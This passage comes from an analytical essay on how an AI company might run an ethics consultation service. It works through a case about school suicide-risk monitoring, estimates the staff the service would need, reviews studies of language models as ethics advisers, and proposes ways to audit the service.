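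All four students say they would stop writing anything personal on a school account. If half of the students at risk did the same, the model would find 20 of them instead of 40 but would still wrongly flag 199 others, so only about one flag in 11 would be right. One of the counselors says she and her colleagues can handle 13 alerts a week, but nobody is on duty at night, when she thinks many of the worst messages will arrive.

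### The options and the recommendation

| Option | Main advantage | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the original plan | Covers every student, day and night | Students may not know, and police see every alert |
| Refuse | Nobody reads students' private messages | The district may miss students in danger, or buy a less careful product |
| Use questionnaires instead | Students know what the school is asking and why | Students can hide their feelings, and may get worse the following week |
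| Run a limited trial | Shows what happens after alerts before more students are involved | The model still reads the messages of students who have given no cause for concern |

The questionnaires are a serious alternative. *Screening and Risk Algorithms for Detecting Pediatric Suicide Risk* notes that validated questionnaires are readily available to hospitals, though they capture only one moment. The reviewers also consider asking students about an alert before telling the school. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes a school program whose chatbot asks the student whether it has understood correctly. If the student says no, a clinician reviews the chat within 24 hours. Asking the student first would prevent some false alarms, but a student who is in danger and denies it could wait a day for help.

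The ethics consultant and the engineer recommend a one-semester trial in two schools with 2,000 students, on these conditions:

- The district tells students and parents before the trial starts and lets them opt out. The research organization RAND gives districts similar advice, as K-12 Dive reports.
- The model looks only for suicide risk.
- Alerts go only to counselors, who call the police only if they can't otherwise reach a student in immediate danger.
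- The district pays for a trained person to answer alerts at night. If it can't, the monitoring stops when the counselors go home.
- Nobody can open an alert without logging in. In an investigation published by Fortune (2025), school officials in Vancouver, Washington, accidentally gave reporters links to students' screenshots that had no password. Gaggle now requires a login after 72 hours, but not before, so that emergency contacts can respond quickly.
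- The district records the outcome of every alert and gives the company the totals without names.

The two reviewers state their premises so that others can challenge them. They assume that a private talk with a counselor does little harm to a student who turns out to be fine, and that reaching one student in danger justifies about five such talks. They don't think it justifies five police visits, so they advise refusing if the district can't keep the police out of routine alerts. They also acknowledge that a friend or teacher might have noticed some of the 40 students anyway.

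The psychiatrist dissents and would refuse the request. She thinks it is wrong to search everyone's private writing without grounds for suspicion, even if nobody is ever flagged by mistake. Students in Lawrence made a similar argument when they sued their district over what they called "drag-net searches," according to the Lawrence Journal-World. She also thinks the right to opt out is weak, because some families can't afford another device and opting out may attract attention. Above all, she fears that a teenager who knows adults are reading will stop confiding in the friend who would have found help.

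Her colleagues reply that schools already supervise the accounts they provide, and that telling students makes the monitoring less of an intrusion. She isn't persuaded, and her dissent goes into the record in full. But her colleagues take her last point seriously, so they have the counselors count how many students come to them unprompted.

A vice president outside the sales department accepts the recommendation, and the superintendent agrees to the conditions. The company publishes a summary that includes the dissent.

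### What would reopen the case?

The district's access ends after one semester unless the reviewers renew it. They will reopen the case sooner if an alert goes to the police first or sits unread for an hour, if a student is seriously harmed, if a student or parent makes a credible complaint, or if the company replaces the model. An outside reviewer can suspend the monitoring in the meantime.

Based on the test figures, the engineer expected the model to correctly flag eight students in the two schools and wrongly flag about 40. Instead, the counselors receive 90 alerts, nine of them about students in danger. Thirty of the false alerts come from a single English assignment on *Romeo and Juliet*. The engineer can exclude homework, which would bring the results close to what she expected.

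The trial can't show whether the model finds 80% of the students at risk. Two schools have perhaps ten such students, so luck could easily make the difference between finding six and finding nine, and the counselors may never learn about the ones it misses. The number of students who came to a counselor unprompted fell from 64 to 51, which might be chance or might be the drop the psychiatrist predicted. The reviewers extend the trial for another semester but don't let the district add schools.

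The district later asks to have the model look for threats of violence as well. Since police would have a much larger role, the reviewers open a new case. A software company then cites the trial as a precedent and asks to offer the same monitoring to hundreds of districts. The precedent doesn't cover that plan, because the reviewers relied on counselors they had met and settings they had read. A product on that scale needs advance approval from a board that can set requirements for every district.

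### How many people would the service need?

Suppose cases take 20 hours on average, with the school case taking longer and many simpler ones taking less. Microsoft's 450 sensitive-use cases a year would then take 9,000 hours. A full-time reviewer has about 1,800 working hours a year after vacation and training, so five people could do the work. Even at 40 hours per case, ten people would be enough, and a large AI company could easily afford them.

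There are far more appeals against account bans. Anthropic received about 52,000 in the second half of 2025. Spending 20 hours on each would have taken more than a million hours, the work of over 1,100 full-time staff for those six months. About ten people could handle them at ten minutes each, but that is only enough time to check whether someone broke a rule. Anthropic then banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many as in the previous six months. If users appealed at the same rate, the company would have received about 400,000 appeals.

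Consultation suits a customer's proposed use better than the other three kinds of AI case. Hard cases of this kind are few enough to examine properly, and the right decision often depends on the details. Requests for exceptions mostly need verification. New product features need a board to review them upfront, though a consultant could advise the product team while the design is still easy to change.

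Other staff should handle bans and appeals. The service could still help decide whether to warn a possible victim or call the police, but it would need someone on call who can respond within hours.

### Could a language model do some of the work?

A company that sells language models might want one to give the advice. Some ethicists see promise in this. Sokol (2025), in *Meet your new medical ethicist*, calls ChatGPT a credible ethics adviser for doctors that is always available and endlessly patient, though he recommends a human second opinion on important matters. In an earlier study, *Exploring the potential utility of AI large language models for medical ethics*, six ethicists gave GPT-4's answers to eight cases an average score of 4.1 out of 5.

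Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave 12 models and 25 US physicians 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. In 24 of the dilemmas, neither option won more than 70% of the physicians' votes. The researchers put each dilemma to each model ten times. A typical model gave the same answer at least nine of the ten times in 82% of the dilemmas, and it was no less consistent when the physicians were split.

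The models' consistency here conceals how contested the question is, although consistency is usually a virtue in an adviser and human ethics consultants could use more of it. The models' explanations usually mentioned values on both sides, but a district that asked one model repeatedly would get the same answer each time and might take it for the only reasonable one. If an AI company used that model for every case, the same set of priorities would shape every case.

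Those priorities can be unusual. In four of the 12 models, a patient's right to choose received 6% to 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. The exact weights are uncertain because they depend on how the researchers labeled the values in each case. When other physicians relabeled the cases, the full ranking of values stayed the same for only two models.

Asking several models would reveal some of the disagreement. Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, put 60 short dilemmas to five models. Any two models agreed 79% of the time on average, and at least one dissented in 27 of the 59 cases that all five answered. In 13 of those, the sole dissenter was Llama-3-8B, a small, older model, so the other four disagreed among themselves in only 14 cases, about a quarter of the 59. The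 researchers also compared the models' reasons in seven cases with a unanimous "no" and found substantial differences in two.

AI companies have since released stronger models, so the percentages may be out of date. A more lasting problem is that both studies gave the models a finished description of the case. In the second study, the typical description was 18 words long. The school district's request mentioned neither the police officer nor the girl who had stopped talking about her feelings. Benjamin Krohmal, who directs a hospital ethics center, says in Kusterbeck (2024), *Clinicians Are Turning to AI Tools for Help with Ethical Decisions*, that talking to everyone involved very often resolves a dispute or turns up facts that change the answer. A current AI agent could read the district's settings and might well spot the officer's address, but it is less clear that the girl would tell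 it what she told the reviewers.

Byrnes and Robinson (2025) argue in *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations* that an AI's advice is superfluous if staff may ignore it, because they will follow it only when they already agree. They add that if staff must follow the advice, nobody can stop the AI's mistakes. Human consultants' advice is usually optional too, but Byrnes and Robinson answer that a human gives reasons, replies to objections and learns about the case from the staff, so the decision becomes a shared one.

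Language models can now hold that kind of conversation, which weakens the argument. But Byrnes and Robinson also doubt that an AI's explanation would be the real reason for its advice. They compare the AI to an obstetrician who recommends a cesarean section because he wants to play golf, then looks up respectable medical reasons for it. The AI they discuss is a chatbot that explains another program's recommendation, but a model's account of its own advice could be misleading in the same way. Reviewers can still check whether a stated reason is good, but they can't rely on it to predict the model's advice in the next case, which matters if the company wants to build up precedents.

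An AI company has a further reason for caution, because its model would be advising on whether to sell that model. Managers may also find a model's advice easier to dismiss than a person's. The bioethicist Craig Klugman tells Kusterbeck that it is probably easier to ignore an algorithm than a person who has written a note in the patient's chart.

Models could help more safely with triage and precedent search. A model could read incoming requests and pick out those that seem to meet a trigger. But if it wrongly screened out the school case, no reviewer would see it, so staff should recheck a random sample of the requests it rejects.

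A model could also search thousands of old cases in seconds, but it might wrongly treat a familiar case as a match. Researchers who altered well-known ethics puzzles found that models sometimes missed the change and gave the usual answer, according to MLO's *Potential medical ethics errors in AI* (2025). *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation* (2026) tested eight models on 986 questions about Chinese rules on reproductive medicine and found all of them poor at citing the rules behind their answers. Any precedent a model finds should therefore link to the original record, which a reviewer should read.

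*Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (Bisson, Voelker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that medical AI agents keep a record of the ethical tradeoffs they considered, and that hospitals record the name of anyone who can override the agents. The paper offers no evidence that these records improve decisions, but an AI company could adopt both ideas with little effort. It could also have several models criticize the reviewers' draft recommendation. This might catch a mistake, and the reviewers would lose only a few minutes to a poor objection.

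### How would anyone know that the service was failing?

A consultation service can exist for years without influencing much. Employees might not bring cases to it, managers might ignore its advice, or its approvals might become routine. The company could publish figures that would reveal each problem, though they would all need careful interpretation.

| Failure | Figures to publish | How they could mislead |
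|---|---|---|
| Nobody asks | Requests by source, and sensitive uses that an audit finds among customers who never had a review | Few requests may mean that the written rules are clear |
| Managers ignore the advice | Recommendations that managers rejected or weakened, and conditions still in force at the review date | Reviewers may learn to recommend only what managers will accept |
| Approvals become routine | Hours per case, cases in which reviewers heard from affected outsiders, refusals, new conditions and dissents | Reviewers may add trivial conditions to look strict |

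An audit would be the best way to find cases the service has missed. Suppose the company picks 200 customers at random from education, health care and policing, and asks each for the documents that reviewers would request. If 20 of them have a use that should have triggered a review but didn't, the service has missed cases at about a tenth of the company's customers in those fields.

An outside auditor could test the reviews by submitting fictional requests, as GAO's investigators did with their invented medical device. The school district's original plan would make a good test request. Reviewers who approved it without asking who receives the alerts would fail the test, and the company should publish that result along with the others.
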